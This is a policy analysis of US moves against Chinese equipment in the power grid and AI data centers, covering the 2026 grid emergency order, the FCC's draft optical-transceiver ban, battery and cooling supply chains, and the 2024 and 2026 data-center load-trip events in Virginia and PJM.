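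Second, the Secretary must find that the transaction poses an undue risk of sabotage, unauthorized access or supply disruption on the grid, an undue risk of catastrophic harm to critical infrastructure or the economy, or some other unacceptable risk to national security. The last option is broad enough to cover almost any purchase the government objects to.

Purchases from German or Japanese companies can therefore continue unless they involve a covered supplier, whereas the FCC's inverter rule makes no exception for allies. Boucher called it an open question how the order will affect Chinese companies' factories in other countries. The text seems to cover them. A private company in China is under the Chinese government's jurisdiction, which makes it a Covered Foreign Entity, and the order extends to any business that such an entity owns. A plain reading gives these results, though the department's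 rules may change them:

| Transformer bought after August 26, 2026 | Supplier or component covered? | Can the Secretary bar it? |
|---|---|---|
| Made in China by a Chinese company | Yes | Yes, if it poses a listed risk |
| Made in China by a European company's subsidiary | Yes, under Chinese jurisdiction | Yes, if it poses a listed risk |
| Made in Mexico by a Chinese-owned company | Yes, through ownership | Yes, if it poses a listed risk |
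| Made in South Korea, with a Chinese monitoring unit | Yes, if the unit is a critical component | Yes, if it poses a listed risk |
| Assembled in Texas by a Chinese-owned company | Yes, through ownership | Apparently not |

The last row follows from the definition of "foreign-produced", which excludes anything manufactured, produced or assembled in the United States. Read literally, the definition would let a Chinese company avoid the purchase ban by assembling transformers in Texas from imported parts, although the Secretary might still be able to block imports of some of the electronics. The security risk would depend on who supplied and maintained those electronics, wherever the company assembled the transformers.

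The Secretary can also approve a risky purchase with conditions, issue licenses, and publish a list of pre-qualified vendors and equipment. Utilities need that list soon, because waiting for a decision on every transformer could put a new substation well behind schedule.

### Powers over installed equipment

After making the same findings, the Secretary may impose conditions on foreign equipment installed before the order. These may require owners to identify, monitor, disconnect, replace or remove the equipment, or to isolate it from networks. Before ordering isolation or anything more drastic, the Secretary must consider the effects on reliability and safety, whether secure replacements are available, and whether essential service can continue. The work can proceed in phases.

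The 2020 order had also proposed a system that would let the government require owners to remove prohibited components already on the grid, according to Clifford Chance's *US power grid supply chain restrictions* (2026), although Latitude Media described the power to remove equipment as new. Boucher doubted that the government would remove every Chinese battery, because he thought this would eliminate about 95 percent of the country's storage systems. He expected it to remove only equipment from suppliers that officials consider high-risk.

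The order provides no money. Clifford Chance noted that it does not specify whether the government would compensate projects for forced replacements or extend the federal deadlines those projects might then miss. When the FCC ordered small carriers to remove Huawei equipment, Congress created a reimbursement program, but a shortage of money still delayed the work for years. A removal order for transformers would probably face the same shortage, and transformers are more expensive and have fewer suppliers.

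The Energy Department must publish rules by December 24, 2026, but had not done so as of early December. In September it asked for public comments on how to carry out the order and held a webinar to explain its questions (Department of Energy's *CESER Holds Industry Engagement Webinar Covering Recent Bulk-Power System Executive Order* (2026)). The comment period ended on October 9. The department also has until late February 2027 to recommend changes to federal purchasing rules.

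### The transformer shortage

Barring suppliers is harder when buyers have few alternatives. Bazilian, Derentz and colleagues cited NERC figures for 2024 showing that buyers usually waited about 120 weeks for a transformer, and up to 210 weeks for a large one. With a 210-week wait, a utility that ordered a large transformer on the day the rules are due would receive it in January 2031. Utilities also report paying four to six times what transformers cost before 2022.

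The United States has historically imported about 80 percent of its large transformers. Domestic production is difficult to expand because only one American company, Cleveland-Cliffs, makes the special steel that most of the transformers' cores require. In April 2026 the president determined that this steel and the country's transformer supply were essential to national defense, according to the Department of Energy (2026).

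China has historically supplied only a small share of the large transformers that American utilities buy. But Boucher has seen Chinese imports quadruple since 2023, which he linked to demand from data centers. The AI growth that the order cites as a reason for caution is therefore also pushing buyers toward Chinese suppliers. If the department barred those purchases without finding replacements, some data centers would wait longer for power. Removing transformers already in service would do more harm, because their owners would also be waiting for new ones.

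Some utilities expect little disruption. Boucher said many have avoided Chinese equipment for years, partly because of the 2020 order. Deseret News (2026) reported that Rocky Mountain Power, which serves Utah, did not seem to expect higher rates, since it began removing foreign security threats years ago.

Batteries may be harder to replace than transformers. Boucher called batteries the biggest concern because China dominates the supply chain and American factories cannot yet meet demand. Willey, Derentz and colleagues found that China was only the third-largest source of American battery storage imports in the first half of 2026, after South Korea and Japan, but warned that systems from allied countries often contain Chinese parts. They recommended concentrating on battery management systems, the electronics that supervise the cells, because someone could access and manipulate them remotely.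 Securing these systems would be a much smaller task than replacing every Chinese cell.

### What counts as an "initiated" purchase

The order applies to transactions "initiated" after August 26, 2026, but does not define the word, as Davis Wright Tremaine pointed out. This matters because buying a transformer takes years. WAPA ordered its JSHP unit almost two years before the company shipped it. If a utility signed a contract in June 2026 for delivery in 2028, officials might decide that the transaction began with the contract and is therefore exempt. They could also count the later importation or installation as a separate transaction, since the order lists each of these steps. Another clause applies the prohibitions despite existing contracts, so signing before August 26 may not protect the buyer.

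Davis Wright Tremaine warned that the department could block a particular purchase even before it publishes the rules. A cautious utility might therefore avoid any supplier with a Chinese connection, even for equipment the government would have allowed. A one-sentence definition, such as one based on the date of a binding contract, would prevent much of this caution.

*Trump declares emergency, moves to block some foreign-made equipment from grid* (Walton, 2026) reports that equipment manufacturers asked for clearer rules on digital products, whose country of origin can be hard to determine. An American company might sell a monitoring program written by engineers in several countries and hosted and updated by another company. For security, it matters most who can change the program after installation, which a country-of-origin label would not show.

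### Testing and isolation as alternatives to bans

Industry groups welcomed the order's aim but argued that restrictions should be based on a product's function and capability instead of geography (Trabish, 2026, *Trump ban on foreign grid components sparks industry concern over cost, practicality*). This criticism is persuasive for transformers, because the parts that could receive a hostile command are a small share of the machine.

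A transformer can do its main job without an outside data connection. Its owner can block most ways of attacking it from abroad by disconnecting the manufacturer's remote access, or by letting data out but no commands in. The owner could also replace the monitoring unit with one from a trusted supplier, for far less than the price of a new transformer. Ports can likewise replace the electronics on Chinese cranes and keep the steel structure.

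Testing is also limited because manufacturers build large transformers to order, so examining one reveals little about the next. Laboratories could learn more from the monitoring units and controllers, since manufacturers use similar models in many machines. Even then, a test could miss a well-hidden flaw. Chinese vendors must also report flaws to their government, within two days according to Culler and colleagues, so isolating equipment is valuable even after it passes its tests.

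Neither measure would help if China stopped selling transformers or spare parts. A purchase ban would reduce dependence on China over time, but it would cut off the Chinese supply immediately, and new factories would take years to replace it. Stockpiling spares and ordering more from allied manufacturers would protect against both an embargo and a successful attack.

The case for a ban is stronger for equipment that controls the grid than for transformers. Mabee reported that Doubletree Systems, the California company that marketed JSHP's transformers, also sold systems for monitoring and automating substations. Doubletree's website had described the company as part of XJ Group, a subsidiary of China's state-owned grid company. Mabee relied largely on company web pages, which do not establish who owned Doubletree when he wrote. But if a Chinese state company controlled such a supplier, the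 supplier's substation software would be a greater concern than its transformers, because the software communicates with many devices at once and needs regular updates.

The Energy Department has not ruled out this approach. In September it asked about separating networks, restricting access, monitoring, replacing firmware and keeping spares, and how each compares with removal in cost and remaining risk, according to Ampyx Cyber's *EO 14421 RFI* (2026). It also asked what owners know about their installed equipment, including firmware versions and remote connections. Some owners may not have complete records.

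Mabee complained in 2021 that no federal rule required anyone to test Chinese equipment for security flaws before or after installation. The 2026 order gives the Secretary enough authority to demand such tests but does not itself require any.

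## The proposed US ban on Chinese optical transceivers

On August 4, 2026, Reuters reported that the FCC was drafting a ban on imports of new Chinese optical transceivers, the small modules at each end of a fiber link that turn electrical signals into light and back. Chinese companies make most of the world's supply, and a large AI data center can contain millions of them. As of early December, the FCC had not announced a ban, and officials were reportedly considering limiting it to a future generation of modules.

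### Why AI clusters need so many

Companies train large AI models on thousands of processors at once. Each processor handles part of the calculation, and the processors repeatedly have to combine their results before any can continue. Copper cables can carry data at the necessary speed for only a few meters, which is enough inside a rack of servers but not across a hall. Longer connections use optical fiber, with a transceiver at both ends.

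The number of transceivers grows quickly because the processors connect through several layers of switches. A cluster with 10,000 processors and three layers of switches, each able to carry all the processors' traffic, has about 10,000 links between the processors and the first layer and another 10,000 between each layer and the next. If all 30,000 links were fiber, with a transceiver at each end, the cluster would need 60,000 transceivers, or six per processor. Operators need fewer in practice because they use copper for the shortest links. The Foundation for American Innovation's *China's Hidden Point of Leverage* (2026), a think tank commentary, counted nearly 18,500 transceivers in a single cluster of Nvidia's GB200 processors.

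Inside the module, a signal processor prepares the outgoing data and a laser sends it down the fiber as light. A detector picks up the incoming light, and the signal processor recovers the data from it. A small controller with its own firmware adjusts the laser and monitors the temperature. A slow management link, separate from the data, connects the controller to the host, which is the switch or server that holds the module. The host uses this link to identify the module and check its condition, and can also load new firmware through it.

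The industry names modules by speed, so an 800G module carries 800 gigabits of data per second and a 1.6T module carries 1.6 terabits, twice as much. The research firm TrendForce predicted that shipments of 800G and faster modules would rise from 24 million in 2025 to nearly 63 million in 2026, according to LEDinside.

### What the FCC is drafting

Reuters based its August report on four sources. They said officials hoped to publish the ban and put it into force before the end of the year, but might still change or shelve it (Schuman, 2026, *With FCC ban on new Chinese-made optical transceivers for DCs likely*). Three industry officials separately confirmed the discussions to Politico (Hendel and Desrochers, 2026, *Trump's China crackdown could target AI data center gear*).

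The stated purpose was to stop Chinese companies from stealing data, installing malware or disrupting service at American data centers. Officials also wanted to avoid repeating the experience with Huawei, whose equipment had become deeply embedded in American networks before Washington ordered carriers to remove it. The draft therefore covers only new models. It would leave installed modules in place and is meant to limit dependence on future ones.

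The Pentagon had acted first, in October 2025, when Deputy Secretary Stephen Feinberg recommended adding eight companies to its list of Chinese military companies, including the two largest Chinese transceiver makers, Zhongji Innolight and Eoptolink. The Pentagon listed Innolight in June 2026. According to Fierce Network's *Proposed U.S. ban on Chinese optical transceivers threatens AI data center boom*, government contractors may not buy supplies from listed companies, but private data center owners still can. Electronics360 reported that Innolight disputed the designation. The listing concerns the company's alleged military ties and is not a finding about its modules.

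The draft ban was separate from the FCC's final rules on equipment authorization, which deal with components from companies already on the Covered List. The FCC had not listed Innolight or Eoptolink. Some news reports in September nonetheless gave the impression that the danger to Chinese suppliers had passed. *중국산 광트랜시버, 美 규제서 제외…AI 데이터센터 업계 '안도'* (Kwon, 2026) reported that the FCC had left transceivers out of the final rules, and *China optical transceivers avoid US FCC curbs as NPO, CPO battle* (Lee and Cheng, 2026) reported that transceivers had avoided the restrictions.

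The FCC was still working on the proposed ban in November, according to a Reuters report carried in AsiaOne's *Microsoft presses Trump to scuttle ban on Chinese data centre tech* (2026). Officials were considering a ban on Chinese modules that can handle 3.2 terabits per second, twice the speed of the 1.6T generation. The FCC has not discussed the proposal publicly.

Some members of Congress want a narrower rule sooner. On September 25 a bipartisan group introduced a bill to keep Chinese transceivers out of sensitive government systems, according to AsiaOne's *US lawmakers aim to keep China's datacenter tech out of sensitive government* (2026). Its sponsors are the Republican senators John Cornyn and Dave McCormick and the Democrats John Fetterman and Ruben Gallego. Supporters fear that Beijing could use the modules to interrupt access to American AI tools and cloud services, according to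 the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *美议员寻求将中国数据中心技术排除在敏感政府系统之外* (2026). Starting with government systems is sensible because the government can choose its own suppliers without slowing commercial data center construction.

### Whether a transceiver is a security risk

The market research firm Cignal AI called the comparison with Huawei spurious. Huawei sold base stations and switches that operators, and sometimes Huawei itself, managed remotely. A transceiver has no outside management connection of its own, so its owner manages it through the host, which usually comes from a non-Chinese company. Cignal AI added that a transceiver cannot store or analyze the data passing through it, and that large cloud companies often encrypt the link. It concluded that there was "no bona fide security risk."

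The geopolitical analyst Irina Tsukerman disagreed. She told Schuman that modern transceivers often contain firmware, memory and management interfaces, and that some may be able to influence how a data center monitors and manages its traffic. She listed dangers including compromised firmware updates, false diagnostic readings and delayed replacement parts. Aman Mahapatra, a technology consultant quoted in the same article, called the transceiver "a comparatively dumb device" and thought the near-term risk of spying was small.

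The critics have the better argument about data theft. A spying module would have to pick out useful information from an enormous stream and then send it out of the building. Fierce Network noted that stealing data through a transceiver is not very easy. If the host encrypts the traffic before it reaches the module, the module handles only scrambled data. But Cignal AI said only that cloud companies use such encryption "in many cases". The standard it named, MACsec, is for Ethernet, and some AI clusters use other kinds of network.

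Malware would have to get from the module into the host. That is conceivable, since the host reads information from the module, but it would also require a weakness in the host, which the host's maker could fix whatever the brand of module.

Encryption does not prevent disruption, because a failed module breaks its link whether or not the data is encrypted. Data centers cope with failed modules by keeping spares and routing traffic around the fault, but many modules failing together would be much harder to handle. Without an outside connection to the modules, the maker could not send a command to shut them down. It would have to hide a trigger in the firmware before delivery or persuade the owner to install a harmful update, which the owner can first test on a few modules.

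Supporters of a ban would need to show more than the presence of firmware, since American modules also contain it. To make a convincing case, they would need to demonstrate, on a module that data centers buy, that its maker could harm the host or disable many modules at once despite ordinary precautions. Critics would need to show that hosts treat modules as untrusted, that owners control every firmware update, and that independent laboratories can detect altered firmware. So far, both sides have relied mostly on general descriptions of the technology.

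No tampered transceiver is publicly known. Schuman described the analysts' concern as "hypothetical at the moment", and none of the officials or lawmakers quoted in the debate named a compromised product. The public evidence is weaker than it was for port cranes because nobody has publicly identified a hidden channel in a transceiver.

The FCC may not need such evidence. According to *不少对美"光模块禁令"的解读，混淆了一些概念* (2026), an analysis on the Chinese news site 观察者网, the Covered List law requires a national security finding and a capability that creates risk, such as viewing or redirecting traffic. The law also covers equipment that could let someone disrupt a network remotely, or that "otherwise" poses an unacceptable risk. That last category is so broad that the FCC could restrict the transceivers even if the critics are right about the technology.

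Flavio Villanustre, chief information security officer of LexisNexis Risk Solutions, proposed requiring tests and quality controls instead of a blanket ban. Testing suits transceivers better than transformers, because factories make huge numbers of nearly identical modules and a laboratory can sample every delivery. But testing would not help if Chinese suppliers stopped delivering. Two networking equipment vendors who spoke to Fierce Network guessed that dependence on those suppliers was the administration's real worry. That dependence is also the most persuasive reason to restrict Chinese modules, because it is a risk even if nobody has tampered with one.

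### How much of the supply is Chinese

Published estimates of China's share range from 56 percent to more than 70 percent, mainly because they measure different things. TrendForce's *China Accounts for 56% of Global Optical Module Manufacturing* (2026) measures contract manufacturing capacity. Counterpoint Research's *Innolight, Coherent, Lumentum* (2026) gives both the number of modules and their sales value. Other figures, including those in The Next Web's *The US wants Chinese optics out of its AI data centres* and Newswav's *From optical modules to chips*, cover only the fastest modules.

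| Share | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 46% | Manufacturing capacity of Innolight, Eoptolink and a third exporter, 2026 | TrendForce |
| 56% | Manufacturing capacity of all Chinese module makers, 2026 | TrendForce |
| About 60% | Revenue of Chinese suppliers from data center modules | Counterpoint Research |
| Nearly two thirds | Number of modules from Chinese suppliers | Counterpoint Research |
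| Over 60% | Innolight and Eoptolink together, modules of 800G and faster | The Next Web |
| 50–70% | Innolight alone, 1.6T modules, 2025 | Newswav |

Claims that Chinese companies hold more than 70 percent of the market are most plausible for 1.6T modules. If Innolight alone had 50 to 70 percent of that market, Eoptolink's sales could easily bring the Chinese share above 70 percent. But that would not support the same claim about all transceivers.

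If Chinese companies sell two thirds of the modules but receive 60 percent of the revenue, as Counterpoint's figures indicate, their average module sells for about a quarter less than other companies' modules. They may charge less for the same product, sell more of the slower models, or both.

Estimates of Innolight's market share differ partly because the market is changing fast. Counterpoint put its share at about 27 percent of revenue in 2025. Cignal AI, which counts data center optical components, put it at 34 percent in the first quarter of 2026 ($2.6 billion of $7.7 billion), up from 25 percent a year earlier.

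### Who could replace the Chinese modules

The main American competitors are Coherent, with about 17 percent of the market by revenue, and Lumentum, with about 6 percent. Applied Optoelectronics is much smaller, with $81 million in component revenue in the first quarter of 2026, about 3 percent of Innolight's. Counterpoint did not expect Coherent and Lumentum to be able to replace Innolight's and Eoptolink's volume within 12 to 24 months.

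These American companies do not necessarily manufacture in America. Coherent, for example, makes some products in China. One of the vendors Fierce Network interviewed said nobody was building transceivers in the United States at any volume. Both vendors thought a rushed effort to start production would take two to three years, and moving the entire supply chain could take five to ten. The first vendor said customers expected to pay 5 to 7 percent more for American-made equipment, while manufacturers thought the premium would be closer to 25 percent.

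Assembling and testing modules, which requires aligning lasers and fibers with extreme precision, is the hardest part to replace. Much of the technology inside Chinese modules comes from elsewhere. Innolight and Eoptolink buy signal processors from the American companies Broadcom and Marvell, and lasers and optical chips from Lumentum, Coherent and Japan's Mitsubishi Electric. A ban would therefore take customers away from some of the American companies it was supposed to help, at least until other module makers could use those parts.

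TrendForce estimated that Chinese manufacturers had only 16 percent of global capacity in 2025 for two of the most important types of laser used in AI clusters, though it expected their share to reach almost 28 percent by 2028. One vendor told Fierce Network that most lasers "come through China," which seems wrong for these lasers. Some lasers made elsewhere may pass through China for assembly, which could explain the claim.

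Lasers are already scarce, so even a new module factory might not get enough. Nvidia has reserved much of the capacity for one important type, and waiting times extend beyond 2027, according to LEDinside.

Replacing Chinese modules would not end American dependence on Chinese materials. Many of the lasers are made on indium phosphide wafers, and China refines about 70 percent of the world's indium, according to *Chinese Optical Transceiver Ban*, a post by the electronics distributor Fusion Worldwide. TrendForce warned that China could respond to a ban by restricting exports of these wafers. Cignal AI said China's export controls on rare earths could also target optical isolators, small parts that stop light from reflecting back into a laser.

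Washington has started to fund other sources of transceivers. Electronics360 reported that Coherent signed a letter of intent to receive money under the CHIPS Act, which subsidizes semiconductor production. An industry analyst told Fierce Network that a ban would need this kind of support to succeed. Otherwise, companies would have to invest heavily in factories whose customers might return to Chinese suppliers if Washington lifted the ban.

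### What would count as Chinese

Innolight and Eoptolink have built high-volume production lines in Thailand, and Innolight does business outside China as TeraHop. Cignal AI asked whether a TeraHop module assembled in Malaysia with a Marvell processor and Lumentum optics would count as Chinese. It also asked what would happen if the American network company Cisco put its own label on an Innolight module.

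The FCC could define the banned products in at least three ways, with very different results for a new model:

| New module | Ban on Chinese companies | Ban on production in China | Ban on all foreign production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innolight, made in China | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| Innolight, made in Thailand | Banned | Allowed | Banned |
| Coherent, made in China | Allowed | Banned | Banned |
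| American company, made in Malaysia | Allowed | Allowed | Banned |

The FCC used the broadest approach for inverters. If it did the same for transceivers, almost every new model would need an exemption, since so few are made in the United States. Manufacturers could easily avoid a ban on transceivers made in China by moving assembly to another country. Cignal AI thought the Reuters report hinted at a ban based on which company makes the transceiver. Such a ban would fit the stated concern about Chinese control better than either alternative, but the FCC would still have to decide how to treat relabeled modules.

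"New" is also hard to define. Manufacturers keep revising 800G and 1.6T modules to cut costs or use different parts, and Cignal AI expected these revisions to count as new models. A ban that seemed to exempt existing products could therefore remove them from the market within a few years. TrendForce said the restrictions might also cover network switches with built-in optical parts. If so, American switch makers would have to check the origin of those parts before applying for FCC authorization.

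### Lobbying and the proposed speed limit

Microsoft and other companies met officials from the White House science office and the National Security Council a few weeks after the first Reuters report. The companies argued that a ban could damage the American lead over China in AI by slowing data center construction. Microsoft has 35 data centers under construction in the United States and 134 more planned, according to the research company Cleanview. It declined to comment when Reuters revealed the lobbying in November.

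The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a lobby group for technology companies, had written to the FCC on August 13, asking it not to list transceivers. ITI's general counsel, John Miller, told Reuters that a ban could halt data center construction. He said many cloud companies have already bought their AI chips, which could sit unused until the companies had transceivers to connect them.

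The warning is credible for a sudden, broad ban, because the suppliers' customers cannot find enough modules elsewhere. It is less convincing for a ban on new models alone, and much less convincing for a ban that starts at 3.2T modules. Morgan Stanley expected production of 3.2T modules to increase only from 2028, with widespread installation in 2029. Until then, companies could keep buying 800G and 1.6T modules, and American manufacturers would have two years or more to expand.

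The House Select Committee on China wants the FCC to go ahead with the ban. It wrote that a "Pentagon-listed Chinese military company" should not be wiring American data centers. A 3.2T threshold would only partly satisfy the committee, since Innolight could still sell slower modules.

The threshold also has little to do with tampering. A 1.6T module has the same basic parts as a 3.2T module, including a controller with firmware, and someone could use either to disrupt a data center. The threshold makes more sense as a way to reduce dependence on Chinese suppliers. Innolight is well placed to lead the 3.2T market, and keeping its modules out of future data centers would be cheaper than replacing them later.

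A long delay also has drawbacks. Mahapatra advised companies to secure transceivers for everything they plan to build through 2028 before the FCC publishes its rule, because panic buying would use up the non-Chinese supply. Large cloud companies can negotiate directly with manufacturers, but smaller data center operators often rely on distributors of cheaper Chinese modules and could face higher prices and longer waits. If buyers also stock up on Chinese modules, the threat of a ban could temporarily increase dependence on Chinese suppliers, which the ban is meant to reduce.

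### China's warnings and its own exposure

After the August report, China's embassy in Washington said Beijing would take "all necessary measures" against any action that materially harmed its interests. In November it again accused the United States of stretching the idea of national security. *What Washington risks by tightening tech curbs on China?* (2026), an editorial in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, argued that this approach could undermine the AI development Washington wants to accelerate.

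China's commerce ministry announced countermeasures on August 5, the day after the report. It required case-by-case review of exports of drones and their key components to the United States, and barred an American company, Compliance Testing, from doing business in China for working with the FCC. Beijing presented these steps as a response to earlier American restrictions, including the drone ban, so they may not have been a reaction to the transceiver draft, but they show that Beijing is willing to retaliate against FCC decisions.

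Beijing could do far more damage by withholding transceivers or the materials for them, but it would also hurt its own companies. Innolight earned 61.7 percent of its revenue in the United States in the first quarter of 2026, and Eoptolink gets 96 percent of its revenue from exports, according to The Next Web. Chinese customers could not quickly replace lost American orders, because US controls on advanced AI chips leave many of them with clusters that use slower modules. Cignal AI called this "mutually assured destruction." The risk to both sides makes an embargo unlikely in ordinary times, but more likely in a war.

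## Chinese power and cooling equipment in AI data centers

The processors in an AI data center need a steady supply of electricity, and nearly all of that energy becomes heat that the site has to remove. Chinese companies dominate the supply of lithium-ion batteries but sell the United States much less of the other power equipment. Public trade figures don't show how much of the cooling equipment they make. Nobody has publicly identified a hidden device in a data center's power or cooling equipment, though a widely read 2025 report warned that Chinese parts could be used for sabotage.

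### The path of electricity and heat through a site

Electricity from the grid arrives at a substation, where transformers lower its voltage. Cabinets of circuit breakers and switches, called switchgear, then distribute the power through the building and disconnect faulty circuits.

The electricity next passes through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), which switches the computers to a battery the moment the grid voltage drops. According to NERC's *Incident Review*, a large central UPS typically supplies 2 to 5 megawatts (MW), while some sites use thousands of small units inside the racks. The batteries only have to last until diesel generators start. Another design uses a spinning flywheel to supply power while the diesel engine starts. Power supplies in the racks convert the electricity to the direct current that chips need.

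In liquid-cooled servers, pumps push coolant through metal plates attached to the chips, and a heat exchanger transfers the chips' heat to the building's water loop. Chillers, which are large refrigeration machines, cool that water and release the heat outdoors. Building control software reads temperature and pressure sensors and adjusts the pumps, fans and chillers, often through the same kind of programmable logic controller used in port cranes.

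| Equipment | Networked parts | Likely effect of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Substation | Transformer monitors, protective relays | Some or all of the site moves to backup power; a destroyed transformer can take years to replace |
| Switchgear | Digital relays, power meters | One section loses power until staff reset the breakers; a breaker that fails to open can let a short circuit burn equipment |
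| Backup power | Controllers of UPS units, batteries and generators | Often little while the grid works; the computers stop if the grid fails too |
| Racks | Power supplies, management chips in servers | Single servers or racks stop |
| Coolant pumps | Pump drives, valves, leak sensors | Chips overheat and switch themselves off |
| Chillers | Compressor and fan controllers | A whole hall warms up within minutes |
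| Building controls | Central software, logic controllers | Several systems fail together, or staff have to run them by hand |

Operators have little time to react to a cooling failure. In a hall that draws 10 MW and has 50,000 liters of water in its cooling loop, the water warms by about 10°C every three and a half minutes if the chillers stop while the pumps keep running. The chips overheat much sooner if the pumps stop, because only the small amount of liquid around them can absorb their heat. Processors slow down and then switch off when they get too hot, so a cooling failure usually interrupts computing without damaging the chips, though a large leak could do lasting damage.

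Most sites have standby pumps and chillers, so an intruder who controls one pump may achieve nothing. The building controls are more sensitive because an intruder could use them to reach the standby machines as well.

### What the United States buys from China

In May 2026 a lobby group for American producers published the most detailed public count of imports. Coalition for Prosperous America's *America’s AI Boom Has a Trade Policy Blind Spot* put American imports of data center equipment at $653 billion in 2025, more than double the 2020 figure. China's share of the total fell from 41 percent to 11 percent over those years, but the shares differ widely between products:

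| Finished product | China's share of US imports, 2020 | China's share, 2025 | Largest supplier, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers and other computers | 51% | 4% | Mexico |
| Transformers | about 27% | 10% | Mexico |
| Switchgear | 14% | 6% | Mexico |
| Lithium-ion batteries | 44% | 59% | China |

These figures are only a rough guide to what is inside data centers, because the customs categories are broad. The one for transformers also includes power supplies and chargers, and the one for lithium-ion batteries includes batteries for electric cars. Narrower categories can give quite different figures. Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, reported that China's share was still near 30 percent for certain types of transformer and switchgear. The Coalition for a Prosperous America cited Wood Mackenzie figures showing that American utilities imported fewer than 1,500 high-power Chinese transformers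 in 2022 but more than 8,000 between January and October 2025.

Some Chinese transformers may also reach the United States through other countries. China's transformer exports to Vietnam grew by $1.5 billion between 2020 and 2025, and American imports from Vietnam grew by almost the same amount. The lobby group called this a sign of possible rerouting to avoid tariffs and asked for an investigation. The match is suspicious but is weak evidence of rerouting, since Vietnam may be buying Chinese equipment for its own use while its factories sell more to America.

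Dependence on China is greatest in battery components. Data centers and power companies mostly choose lithium iron phosphate batteries for large storage systems because they are cheap, last long and resist overheating. China makes 99 percent of the world's cathode material for these batteries and more than 98 percent of the cells. American factories now assemble many finished storage systems. Their capacity was about 70 gigawatt-hours a year in early 2026, ten times the 2023 level, but imports still supplied about two thirds of the cells installed in the country in 2025.

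A Chinese cathode is a powder and a Chinese cell has no radio or software, so neither can receive a command from Beijing. The risk with these components is that China could stop selling them. The risk of remote sabotage comes from the electronics that control the cells, and the import figures don't show who makes those electronics. A battery's cells and controller can come from different countries, so an "American" battery could have a Chinese controller.

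Lithium-ion figures also don't cover the typical UPS battery. The lobby group estimates that about 90 percent of American demand for UPS batteries is for the older lead-acid type. Lead-acid batteries need small amounts of the metal antimony, and China restricted and then banned antimony exports to the United States in 2024 and 2025.

The lobby group gave no separate figure for cooling equipment from China. Fortune (2026) described Mexico as a critical supplier of wiring and air-conditioning systems for American data centers. A Mexican chiller may still contain a Chinese motor drive or control board, and a buyer would have to ask the manufacturer or open the machine to find out.

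The US government has wavered on whether to restrict this equipment. In early 2026, the Trump administration shelved planned limits on sales of Chinese equipment for American data centers before a summit with Xi Jinping, according to unnamed sources in The Standard's *Trump pauses China tech bans ahead of Xi summit*. The emergency order on grid equipment followed in August, and analysts disagree about how much of the equipment inside a data center it covers.

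### The Gladstone AI report and what followed

The most alarming public claims about Chinese parts in data centers come from Gladstone AI, an American company that studies the national security risks of AI. Its report *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) draws on a year of work and interviews with more than 100 people, including intelligence professionals, AI researchers and executives of companies that build data centers. Harris and Harris also toured a data center with former special forces soldiers in November 2024 to look for weaknesses.

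They wrote that the overwhelming majority of substations contain Chinese-made components that someone could use for sabotage. They added that "back-door electronics are known to have been installed in Chinese-made transformers" and linked to a news story by the broadcaster CBN, which is weak support for saying that such devices "are known" to exist. The best-known claims of this kind concern the transformer that went to Sandia, and the Energy Department has never published what the laboratory found.

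Harris and Harris's best-documented finding concerns a physical attack that does not involve Chinese equipment. A former soldier told them the attack would cost $20,000 to $30,000 and could disable a $2 billion data center. Asked how long repairs would take, the site's head of security answered, "A year? Six months at least." Harris and Harris withheld the method, so outsiders cannot check the cost, but the repair estimate comes from someone who knew the site and is consistent with the long waits for electrical equipment. They also reported that simple, cheap additions could block the cheapest versions of the attack.

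Harris and Harris also worried about the baseboard management controller, a chip in most servers. It monitors temperature and power, keeps running while the server is off, and has deep access to the machine. ASPEED, a Taiwanese company, makes about 70 percent of these chips, so even server owners who avoid every Chinese brand could be exposed if Chinese intelligence compromised the company. Harris and Harris expected it to try but offered no public evidence that it had succeeded.

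They also predicted that China would quietly send transformers and generators to its own data centers, and that Americans would see only longer waits. This is almost impossible to test, because although buyers do wait longer now, they would also wait longer if demand had simply outgrown the factories.

Many passages in the report are also blacked out, including most of the technical detail on sabotage. The report describes one site visit, which is a narrow basis for TIME's headline, *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*. TIME also repeated the claim that many critical components come mostly or exclusively from China, which is much truer of batteries than of transformers or switchgear.

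Official findings since then have not confirmed the claims about implants. The Energy Department's laboratories found no definitive evidence of malicious radios in about 30 inverters, but that was a small sample of a different product. WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (October 2026) called data centers attractive targets partly because they depend on control systems that attackers could manipulate. It also repeated American agencies' warnings about state-backed hackers, who would not need Chinese equipment to get in.

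No government or company has published evidence of an implant in a data center's UPS, batteries, pumps or chillers. This is only mildly reassuring, because no government has published the results of a systematic search.

### How one line fault disconnected 1,500 megawatts

Data centers can fail together without sabotage. At about 7 p.m. on July 10, 2024, a lightning protection device failed on a 230-kilovolt power line in Northern Virginia, where there are many data centers. Automatic equipment disconnected the line and then tried to reconnect it, which usually works because most faults last only a moment. This fault was permanent, so every attempt caused another dip in voltage. The voltage at nearby data centers dipped six times in 82 seconds, falling to between 25 and 40 percent of normal for less than a tenth of a second each time.

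About 1,500 MW of demand dropped off the grid when data centers switched to backup power, as their owners had configured them to do. NERC found that the utility's equipment had not disconnected any of it. Many of the data centers were set to switch to backup after three disturbances in one minute and to stay there until someone reconnected them by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW then left the grid and did not return for hours.

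A sudden loss of demand is a problem for a grid because the power plants are then producing too much, which raises the frequency and voltage. In 2024 operators brought both back to normal without serious trouble. A larger event followed on July 22, 2026, according to PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and several other states. A single failed line led data centers using 2,970 MW to disconnect. This raised the voltage, and data centers using another 1,099 MW disconnected in response. Total demand on PJM's grid fell by about 3,800 MW.

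Shalin Savalia, an engineer who designs data center power systems at Amazon Web Services, blamed the industry's habit of reusing the same design across sites. "Correlated design produced correlated tripping", he wrote in Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*. Each setting for switching to batteries made sense for its own building, where a needless switch does almost no harm and a power failure does a great deal, but nobody had checked how thousands of such settings would behave together.

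Neither event implicates Chinese equipment, but both suggest that a saboteur might not need to attack each building separately. If many sites used the same UPS model, one harmful change to its settings could affect all of them. The change alone would do limited damage, because the computers would keep running on backup power unless the generators failed to start or later ran out of fuel.

Federal regulators have ordered NERC to file its first mandatory standards for such large electricity users by December 31, 2026. PJM expects that rules on which voltage dips a data center must tolerate will follow in 2027. A Power Magazine article urged owners to abandon the counting schemes before then, but warned that some changes require new firmware from equipment makers and others require a redesign that takes years.

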